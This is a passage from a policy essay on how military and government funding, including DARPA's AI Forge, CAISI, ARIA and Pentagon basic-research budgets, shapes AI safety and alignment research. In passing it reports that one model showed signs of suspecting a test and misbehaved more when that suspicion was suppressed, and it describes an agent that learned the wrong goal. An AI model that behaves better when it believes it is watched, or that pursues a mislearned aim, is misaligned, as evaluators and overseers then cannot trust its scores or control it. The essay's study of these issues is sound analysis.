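Military users can pose problems that researchers would not think of themselves. AI Forge asks how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, when the investigator cannot look inside the model. It also asks how an AI agent can work with data at several levels of secrecy without leaking data from one level to another. Stanford's sonar project gained from this kind of pressure in the 1970s, when real ships forced the group to give up a favorite method.

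War may also be an unusually good test of whether a model is aligned. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that conflict involves deception and rapid change, so a model will often face situations unlike its training. Hidden faults are more likely to show up in those situations. Military users also need a model that can deceive an enemy when permitted, without becoming deceptive in general. That is a harder problem than training a model to be honest with everyone, and solving it could teach researchers something about how models learn rules.

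AI Forge's grants are large. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter that supporters reposted on the forum LessWrong, DARPA program manager Matthew Marge offers $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, compared with an average of about $585,000 for the Alignment Project's grants. AI Forge also promises access to the most advanced models and the computers to run them, which few universities can afford.

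It is less clear that security money is steadier. It seems to survive changes of government well. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the US institute, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the program that became AI Forge. This administration might have been less willing to support interpretability and control as civilian safety research. But for an individual laboratory the funding is not steady, because the projects last no more than a year.

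Secret information is a stronger argument, at least for misuse tests. A university group usually can't know which steps in making a biological weapon have defeated real attempts, or how hostile states break into networks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about a dangerous pathogen, but the main obstacle to making a weapon is a laboratory skill that none of the questions covers. The group might judge the model dangerous when it would be little help to an attacker, or clear another model that failed the questions but could teach the skill. Someone with access to intelligence could tell the group what to test, or at least that it was testing the wrong thing.

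The argument that misbehaving AI is itself a security problem would help the most kinds of safety research. CNAS distinguishes a misaligned system, which has learned the wrong aim, from one that is merely unreliable. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right anyway. Nobody watching the training could have told whether the agent was learning to reach the coin or to go right.

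A misaligned system may get better at doing the wrong thing as it becomes more capable, whereas an unreliable one usually improves. The think tank CNAS gives the example of a weapon system that learns to pick the wrong targets and then gets better at finding them. On this view, alignment research already has a military use, because a defense agency needs to know whether its own systems will do what it wants. CNAS recommends that NSF, DARPA and IARPA fund foundational alignment research, since companies competing for customers are likely to neglect it.

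This argument is convincing for systems that the military uses or soon will. It also covers some theory, since a proof that a training method produces the intended aim would be useful to any buyer. CNAS is connected to the field through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety research, which supported the paper. Only one of the paper's eight sets of recommendations is about foundational research. Most of the others are about testing, expertise and purchasing, which suggests that a national-security audience finds these easiest to accept.

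### The case against them

Funders who want quick results tend to pay for tests. AI Forge's one-year limit is shorter than the 12 to 18 months between DARPA reviews that computer scientists complained about in 2005. The agencies also planned to revise the list of challenges every six months. By October 2026 the program's application site, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed nine challenges in four areas instead of 15 in three. The new list adds an area called assurance and still includes checking scientific results beyond human expertise, so it isn't obviously narrower. But a professor who hired a student to work on a challenge from June could already find that its wording and its place in the program had changed.

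More testing will not be enough if models behave better in tests than they otherwise would. In 2025, according to CNAS, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations of misalignment, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more. They could do this only because earlier interpretability research had shown how to find and change such parts. An agency that funds tests but not interpretability research may get good scores that it can't trust.

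Relabelling is a smaller danger as long as it changes only the proposal. Newell recast some of his research to get ARPA money, and good work came out of it. The risk is greater when the new description also determines what counts as success. One goal of AI Forge, for example, is to find ways to correct an AI agent's course "without degrading mission performance". A method that made the agent much safer but somewhat slower might fail that test, although a hospital or a power company would gladly use it.

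Funders also sometimes settle a question in advance that researchers should be able to ask. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. The guide takes the position that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make them secure. A team that concluded the military should not use them at all would not have answered the question it was paid to study.

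Secrecy has already affected the American institute, CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, but they don't justify withholding everything. Outside researchers can't correct or build on a test they have never seen, and a young field has few other ways to find its mistakes.

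The most serious moral objection is that safety research will help the military field weapons sooner. On January 9, 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It tells the department's leaders to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any such requirement not set by law. The memorandum also gives each of the department's seven main AI projects six months to show something to a user who might take it over, a demand similar to Heilmeier's.

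In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the language of AI safety makes this easier. Safety engineers have long used terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" strictly. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use them more loosely, so a system can appear to have met a standard that nobody has set. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the kind of figure regulators could compare with a reactor's estimated risk. AI has no agreed figure, and Khlaaf and West think elected governments, rather than AI developers, should decide on one.

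They are right that a test result means little without a threshold. If a military agent exceeds its limits in 1% of trials, officials can call that safe or dangerous depending on whether they want to use it. Their doubts about whether AI performs well enough for military use are less convincing now than in April 2025, because models have become much more capable, but capable systems still need a threshold. Their remedy, proper safety engineering, would also be highly relevant to the military, so their objection is mainly to who sets the standard and how strict it is.

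Whether safety research speeds up the use of AI weapons depends on what is delaying their use. CNAS expects that lack of trust will increasingly be the main obstacle. If so, research that makes a system more trustworthy will lead the military to use it sooner and for more dangerous tasks. But if the department is willing to accept imperfect alignment, as the January memorandum indicates, it will use the systems anyway, and safety research could make them less dangerous without speeding up their use much. Each account is probably true of some systems. The department may accept an unreliable office assistant but still hesitate over an agent that can launch cyberattacks.

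A researcher who objects to all military use of AI can reasonably refuse the money on either view. For other researchers, the kind of work matters. A method that stops an agent from exceeding its authority is useful in almost any setting, but keeping a group of agents on their mission after an enemy has taken over some of them, also a goal of AI Forge, is a more specifically military problem.

### How far the 1970s comparison holds

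In 1975, AI researchers depended on ARPA for perhaps three-quarters of their field's money, and ARPA struggled to show that the armed forces had gained anything from it. Neither is true today. The Alignment Project alone had 16 funders, including governments, companies and charities. As for military use, The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December. The June figure is about half of the three million military and civilian personnel the platform was meant for.

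A new Heilmeier would therefore find it hard to question what AI has done for national defense, but could still easily question what AI safety research has done, because a department that uses AI every day does not necessarily want to pay people to find its faults. Under the January memorandum, decisions about future resources will depend mainly on measures of how much people use the department's AI systems and what those systems contribute to missions. These measures are for AI projects rather than research grants, but if officials applied them to safety research, the measures would favor a tool that thousands of people use over a study that persuades the department to stop using a system.

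The comparison with 1975 fits what happened then better than it fits the popular story. ARPA planned to keep its AI budget level but change what it funded. Something similar has happened at CAISI, which still exists and still has a $10 million budget. But its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help run the center, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to them.

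Some people quoted by ABC News fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. IPTO's budget grew under Fossum while the emphasis on applications stayed.

Having many funders protects researchers only if those funders want different things. In the 1970s Heilmeier hoped NSF would take over basic AI research because it had no military mission. NSF is now helping to run AI Forge, a program in which university teams must match their proposals to national-security priorities. Other researchers can still apply to NSF's other programs, but NSF is less separate from military funders than it was.

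By August 2025 the US military had signed deals with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as noted in *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*, a forum post about the growing ties between AI companies and national security. But Anthropic and the military had a public dispute in early 2026, which CNAS attributes partly to different views on how to deal with unreliable and misaligned models.

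Today's researchers most resemble McCarthy and Minsky in their need for access to equipment. A theorist can work with a small grant from almost anyone, but studying the inside of a very large model takes a lot of computing power and, unless a freely available model will do, the owner's permission. AI Forge can offer both. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities, which could each send only one. Responding did not commit them to anything. If many of the best groups join, the program could redirect the field without any other funder cutting a grant.

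### If AI progress slows

The security case for alignment research depends heavily on continued AI progress. In a March 2026 paper, CNAS argues that alignment will become the main obstacle as models become more capable and the military wants to give them more access and authority. If models stopped improving, this would happen more slowly or not at all. There was no sign of a slowdown when the paper came out, and AI has advanced quickly since.

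Relevance demands would cut little from misuse testing and robustness research, because criminals and hostile states could still misuse existing models and enemies could still attack systems already in service. Interpretability tools for those systems would also still have users. Research on supervising systems much more capable than people would lose more, except in areas of science where AI already outperforms experts. The mathematical theory of alignment would be most at risk, because its supporters often justify it by the dangers of systems that do not exist yet.

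Governments have a second reason to pay for this research, to encourage AI adoption, and it depends less on the threat. When the British government launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar case for federal research on AI reliability and security, citing a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. People would still want trustworthy AI if progress slowed, and companies might want it even more if they could no longer count on the next model to fix the last one's faults. But this reason favors research on everyday reliability, because a company can sell more of a chatbot by reducing its mistakes, without knowing how to control a system that is trying to deceive it.

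A slowdown would also give exploratory research more time to be useful. Suppose a theory of alignment needs 12 years of work. It would come too late if dangerous systems arrived in five years, but would be ready with eight years to spare if they arrived in 20. An agency that plans five years ahead might see the chance of a disaster in that period fall from, say, 30% to 3%, and cut its spending on the subject by nine-tenths, even though the theory had become more likely to be ready in time.

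Fast AI progress is no better for theorists, because it gives an agency good reason to spend its money on whatever can help within a year or two. Research that takes 12 years therefore does badly with a funder that thinks only about the nearest threat, whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly.

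## What funding terms protect exploratory safety research?

The best protection for exploratory safety research is probably to have several funders that are unlikely to cut it in the same year, and enough notice and savings to replace any one of them. Loose relevance tests, reserved budgets, long grants and laws that protect the funder also help. But officials have sometimes kept such arrangements in name while changing what the money paid for, so each needs some check on how it works in practice.

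### Loose wording and the person who applies it

US law lets the Defense Department pay for research that the Secretary considers of "potential interest." The Secretary can delegate that judgment to a much more junior official under a general power mentioned in the notes in the U.S. Code. A program officer can therefore approve a proposal on alignment theory by explaining how the department might one day use the result.

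This test and the 1969 one both leave a lot to personal judgment, but a skeptical official could cite the word "direct" to refuse a project, while a sympathetic one can cite "potential" to approve it. In 1970 the Navy disqualified 29 of its 52 nuclear physics projects. The Chief of Naval Research told GAO that his decisions reflected his view that the program should be about controlling nuclear fusion on earth rather than studying energy sources in the universe, so another chief might have kept most of the projects.

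A relevance test's voting rule can matter as much as its wording. The Air Force's panels of four to 11 people rejected a project if even one member called it irrelevant. Suppose each of seven reviewers, judging independently, has a 10% chance of finding a good project irrelevant. Under the Air Force's rule, the project would have a 52% chance of being rejected. If rejection required a majority of four, the chance would be about 0.3%.

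A sympathetic official can protect research only until they leave or change policy. *S&T for National Security* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of senior academic scientists who advise the US government, quotes an anonymous manager of one service's research program. The manager first asked whether another agency should pay for a proposal, then whether the service had a "customer" for the data, and could consider funding the work only if it did. The manager was applying Heilmeier's question to basic research, although the law then required only potential interest.

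JASON concluded that any improvement had to outlast "the vagaries of the personnel involved at any moment". An agency could publish its loose relevance test and its voting rule, and require written reasons for each rejection. A new director could still change those rules, but would have to do so openly.

### A reserved budget

The Pentagon's 6.1 budget line funds basic research, meaning study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". A theorist therefore does not have to compete directly with someone offering a tool soldiers could use next year.

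Having a budget line for basic research does not guarantee its size. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $2.144 billion for basic research, $207 million less than in 2026, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The Army's share would fall by about a quarter, while the share outside the three services would rise slightly. Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026) shows the Pentagon's total request for science and technology rising from $21.8 billion to $25.2 billion. On those figures, basic research would drop from 10.9% of the total to 8.5%.

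The work that a budget line pays for can also change. JASON's members reviewed the titles of 258 Air Force grants from the 6.1 (basic research) budget and judged that between 25% and 81% of them were not basic research. One title was "Biomimetic Control Methods for Autonomous Munitions". In the Army's 2007 basic research budget of about $500 million, the members could readily identify only $42 million as basic research.

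These numbers are weak evidence of how much money had shifted to applied work. It is hard to judge a project by its title, and the wide range suggests that the members disagreed about the definition. When the Pentagon released the study, it noted that JASON had lacked comprehensive data on the department's more than 5,000 grants. A 2005 National Academies report had found no significant diversion of basic research money to applied projects. But it also found less "unfettered exploration" and strong pressure to serve specific needs, so the two studies agreed on the direction of the change.

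JASON thought part of the problem was that many managers handled both basic and applied research and gave less attention to the smaller, less urgent basic projects. It recommended stronger central control of the basic research money and an advisory committee with outside members. But it acknowledged that a central program could lose touch with the armed services and become a collection of "sand-box" activities.

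A government AI institute could use the same idea on a smaller scale by reserving a fixed share of its grants for projects with no named user. Each year, outside researchers could read a random sample of the funded proposals and publish how many belonged in that share. They would probably disagree less than JASON's members did, because they would have the whole proposal.

### Long fellowships for individual scientists

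The Pentagon spends part of its basic research money on people rather than projects. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship gives a university scientist up to $3 million over five years. In the 2024 competition, the Pentagon received 170 short proposals, invited 27 full proposals and chose 11 fellows.

Someone working on the theory of alignment could plausibly apply for a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. The Office of Naval Research's call for applications, *Class of 2025 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2024), asked for "blue sky" research and for new mathematical approaches to AI. One topic was how to predict the behavior of large networks of machines that learn and make decisions, which is close to a safety problem. Applicants with ideas outside the listed areas could apply under "Other". They had to argue that their work might lead to revolutionary military capabilities,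 but building a device could not be the goal in itself. Fellows report their progress at an annual meeting.

JASON wanted more of this. It argued that, besides the research itself, the department gains experts who know both its needs and the latest science. It gave the example of the organization that the Pentagon set up to counter roadside bombs in Iraq, which started with no links to the relevant researchers. Many of its early projects were relabeled existing work. JASON thought that basic researchers with established links could have helped to sort the promising ideas from the hopeless ones much sooner. An official could make the same argument for supporting alignment theorists before an AI system causes an emergency.

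The fellowships are too few to protect a field. Five classes of 11 fellows, each receiving the maximum, would cost $33 million a year, or about 1.4% of the 2026 basic research budget. They also go to distinguished researchers, who are scarce in a young field. The Navy's program for people earlier in their careers began in 1985 and typically pays $750,000 over three years, according to the Office of Naval Research's *2026 Young Investigators*. That is generous for a theorist, but three years may be too short to fund one doctoral student from start to finish.

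### A law that protects the funder

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA, Britain's version of ARPA, unusual legal protection. The agency may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) predict that only a small fraction of ARIA's ambitious goals will succeed fully. If most of its projects fail, ARIA's leaders can therefore answer that Parliament expected this.

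Ministers cannot use the act to abolish ARIA until late February 2032, ten years after the act became law. Even then, they must consult the agency and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. By contrast, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the technology secretary changed its name and narrowed its remit without new legislation.

Parliament also limited ministers' influence over ARIA's managers. ARIA's chair appoints the chief executive (except the first) and the other executives, and a minister can block or remove an executive only on national security grounds. But a minister appoints the chair and can remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. A minister could therefore replace the chair and wait for the new one to change the management. The wait might be short, because a chief executive's term can last at most five years.

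The largest gap in ARIA's protection is funding. Under the act, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA and attach conditions to them, but there is no minimum amount. The government initially promised £800 million, but that promise is not in the act. A minister who could not abolish ARIA in 2030 could still withhold its funding. The minister can also order ARIA to do or stop anything for national security, and the official notes give the example of ending a particular partnership. Parliament could repeal the whole act at any time.

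The law protects only ARIA's freedom to take risks. ARIA can still attach conditions to its grants, including repayment, so a researcher whose project is failing would need protection in the grant agreement.

### Open calls and longer grants

Studies of the Air Force's contests and of biomedical grants support open topics and long commitments, at least for the companies and scientists they covered. An open call also needs its own budget and reviewers. A panel that funds open and specified proposals from one budget can easily spend it all on the specified topics, where it knows what a good answer looks like. An institute with £10 million could reserve £3 million for the open call and keep any unspent part from moving to the specified one.

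Fewer reviews also help, because a sound project can lose its funding at any review. But the funder might then support a failing project for two or three years before it can stop. The funder loses little if the project is a theorist and two students, but it might lose too much if the project is a group that uses millions of dollars of computing. A funder could reasonably review the computing budget every year and the research only once.

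JASON also recommended training grants, which NSF and the National Institutes of Health already use. A typical grant lasts five years, is renewable and pays for 10 to 15 graduate students a year. Each student is supported for about two years before moving to other funding. Some training grant programs have run for more than 20 years. Because the grant funds training rather than one project, a student could start on interpretability, find that the approach does not work and move to another subject without losing support.

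A five-year grant protects a researcher only if the funder can't easily end it. NSF terminated more than 1,600 research grants in 2025, nearly half of them for research on science and mathematics education, according to the American Institute of Physics. A grant agreement should say when the funder can stop early and how much warning it must give. In 1970, the military services differed in how long they let disqualified projects continue. The Navy let 157 of its 219 run to the end of their contracts, GAO reported. The Air Force gave instructions for closing projects in March and planned to have 139 of its 151 closed by the end of June.

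### A second funder

A laboratory needs enough warning to find new money before its grant ends. For the 2025 Bush fellowships, short proposals were due in late September 2024 and grants were to start the following July or August, nine to eleven months later. A laboratory that lost its funder at a random point in the year would first wait an average of six months for the next deadline of a yearly competition. Replacing a grant would therefore take about 16 months, even if the first application succeeded.

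Suppose a laboratory has 12 employees, spends $1.2 million a year and has $400,000 in savings. The table shows how many months it can continue at full size after one of its funders leaves.

| Share of budget lost | Gap per month | No notice, no savings | Savings only | A year's notice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $75,000 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 40% | $40,000 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 20% | $20,000 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

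Without notice or savings, the laboratory has to let nine people go immediately in the first case, about five in the second and two or three in the third. With savings alone, it can last the necessary 16 months only if it has lost 20% of its budget. With both savings and notice, it can last that long in all three cases, though only just if it has lost 75%.

The larger gap is also harder to fill. A Young Investigator award pays about $250,000 a year, which would cover a 20% loss, and a Bush fellowship pays up to $600,000 a year, which would cover a 40% loss. Together they would not cover a 75% loss, which is $900,000 a year. ARPA may have supplied about that share of the AI field's money in the early 1970s, so even a year's notice might not have saved a laboratory that depended on the agency.

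A laboratory is safer if its second funder commits before the first one leaves, as NSF did when it took over ARPA's materials laboratories. The two funders could agree on a transfer date and share the costs for a year beforehand. However, the first funder may treat the second as an excuse to leave early. In 1970 the Air Force's reviewers rejected the rabies vaccine project partly because they thought a civilian agency should do such research. A laboratory with two funders should ask each to confirm that the other's support is not a reason to withdraw.

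A second funder protects a laboratory much less if both funders depend on the same budget. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%, but if the same budget cut would make both leave, it is 10%. The administration's 2027 budget request, which would reduce Pentagon basic research, would also cut NSF by 54.7%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Congress does not have to agree, but a laboratory funded by the Pentagon and NSF would have reason to worry about losing both at once. A charity or a foreign government would be a better second funder, because different people set its budget.

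### The right to publish

Exploratory research needs other people to build on it, so a grant that forbids publication can waste good work. The Bush fellowships support only unclassified research. In 1985, President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded basic research remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government use classification where it needed control.

An agency can still restrict a document without classifying it. The Pentagon marked JASON's study of how to manage basic research "for official use only". According to *JASON* (2010), by the Federation of American Scientists, which had requested the study's release, officials withheld most of it as "deliberative". They released all of it in May 2010, ten months after the request and only on appeal. The study contained no military secrets that the Pentagon needed to remove.

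Safety research sometimes produces details that are dangerous to publish. A fair agreement would list in advance the details to be withheld, such as the exact questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge, and leave researchers free to publish the method and the overall results. It should also let them publish if the funder has not objected to a specific passage within a set period, such as 30 days. Without this limit, an official who is unsure can delay a paper indefinitely by doing nothing.

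Researchers should also ask for the right to publish results that embarrass the funder. A military office might welcome a paper about a flaw in a rival's model, but not one about a flaw in a system it has just bought. Even a good agreement can't prevent the government from classifying the work later, and it may not help if a company can end the researchers' access to its model.

### Can protected research become complacent?

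The 1970 review found projects that had gone on for years without much scrutiny. The Army supported research on Riemann spaces, a subject in pure mathematics, for 15 years at a total cost of about $343,000. According to GAO, the investigator's reputation seems to have been the main reason for starting the project and also influenced its renewals. The Air Force spent about $102,000 studying the habits of the whistling swan to prevent collisions with aircraft. GAO mentions one reported collision, with a civilian plane in 1962.

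Secrecy can make this worse. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and rejected applicants can't use that law to find out how it chooses its projects. Members of Parliament questioned ARIA's accountability, and especially this exemption, when they debated the bill, according to a House of Lords briefing.

This is a serious objection to open-ended support, but a stricter relevance test is a poor remedy because it measures usefulness to the funder rather than quality. The mathematician might have been doing excellent work, and a dull project on aircraft parts would have passed. It is better to have outside scientists judge the quality of the work every few years, and for the funder to phase out support if the work has not been good. In a small field the reviewers may be friends of the people they review, so some should come from neighboring fields.

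Scrutiny should also depend on cost. The research on Riemann spaces cost about $23,000 a year, and at that price an agency can afford to fund a few mathematicians whose work proves disappointing. It has much more reason to keep checking a safety laboratory that needs millions of dollars of computing. ARIA has some of these checks alongside its freedom. It reports to Parliament every year, the national auditor examines its accounts, and nobody can serve more than two terms as its chief executive.

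### Who can grant these terms

A researcher can negotiate most of the terms that affect a single grant, including a broad description of the aims, the number of reviews, a notice period, support for students until they finish, and a deadline for objections to a paper. Charities and companies can usually agree to these more easily than government agencies, which tend to use standard agreements. A researcher can also look for a second funder before needing one. Saving money is harder with a funder that pays in arrears, as the AI Security Institute normally does, so the savings may have to come from donations or the university. All of this is easier to arrange before accepting the money.

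Only the agency can create an open category, reserve part of its grants for exploratory work, change how its panels vote, or offer fellowships that fund people instead of projects. Researchers can ask for these changes as a group, through their universities or professional societies, but an applicant acting alone has little chance of getting them.

Only a legislature can change the legal relevance test, set up a separate budget line or protect an agency from early abolition. Congress can also protect the funding that covers a grant's indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. If a university receives $1 million for research plus 50% for these costs, a cut to 15% would take away $350,000 while leaving the $1 million unchanged. *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, lists a section of the fiscal year 2026 defense act that prevents the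 Pentagon from changing these rates without consulting researchers' institutions. The same act provides for defense AI institutes that may work on foundational science.
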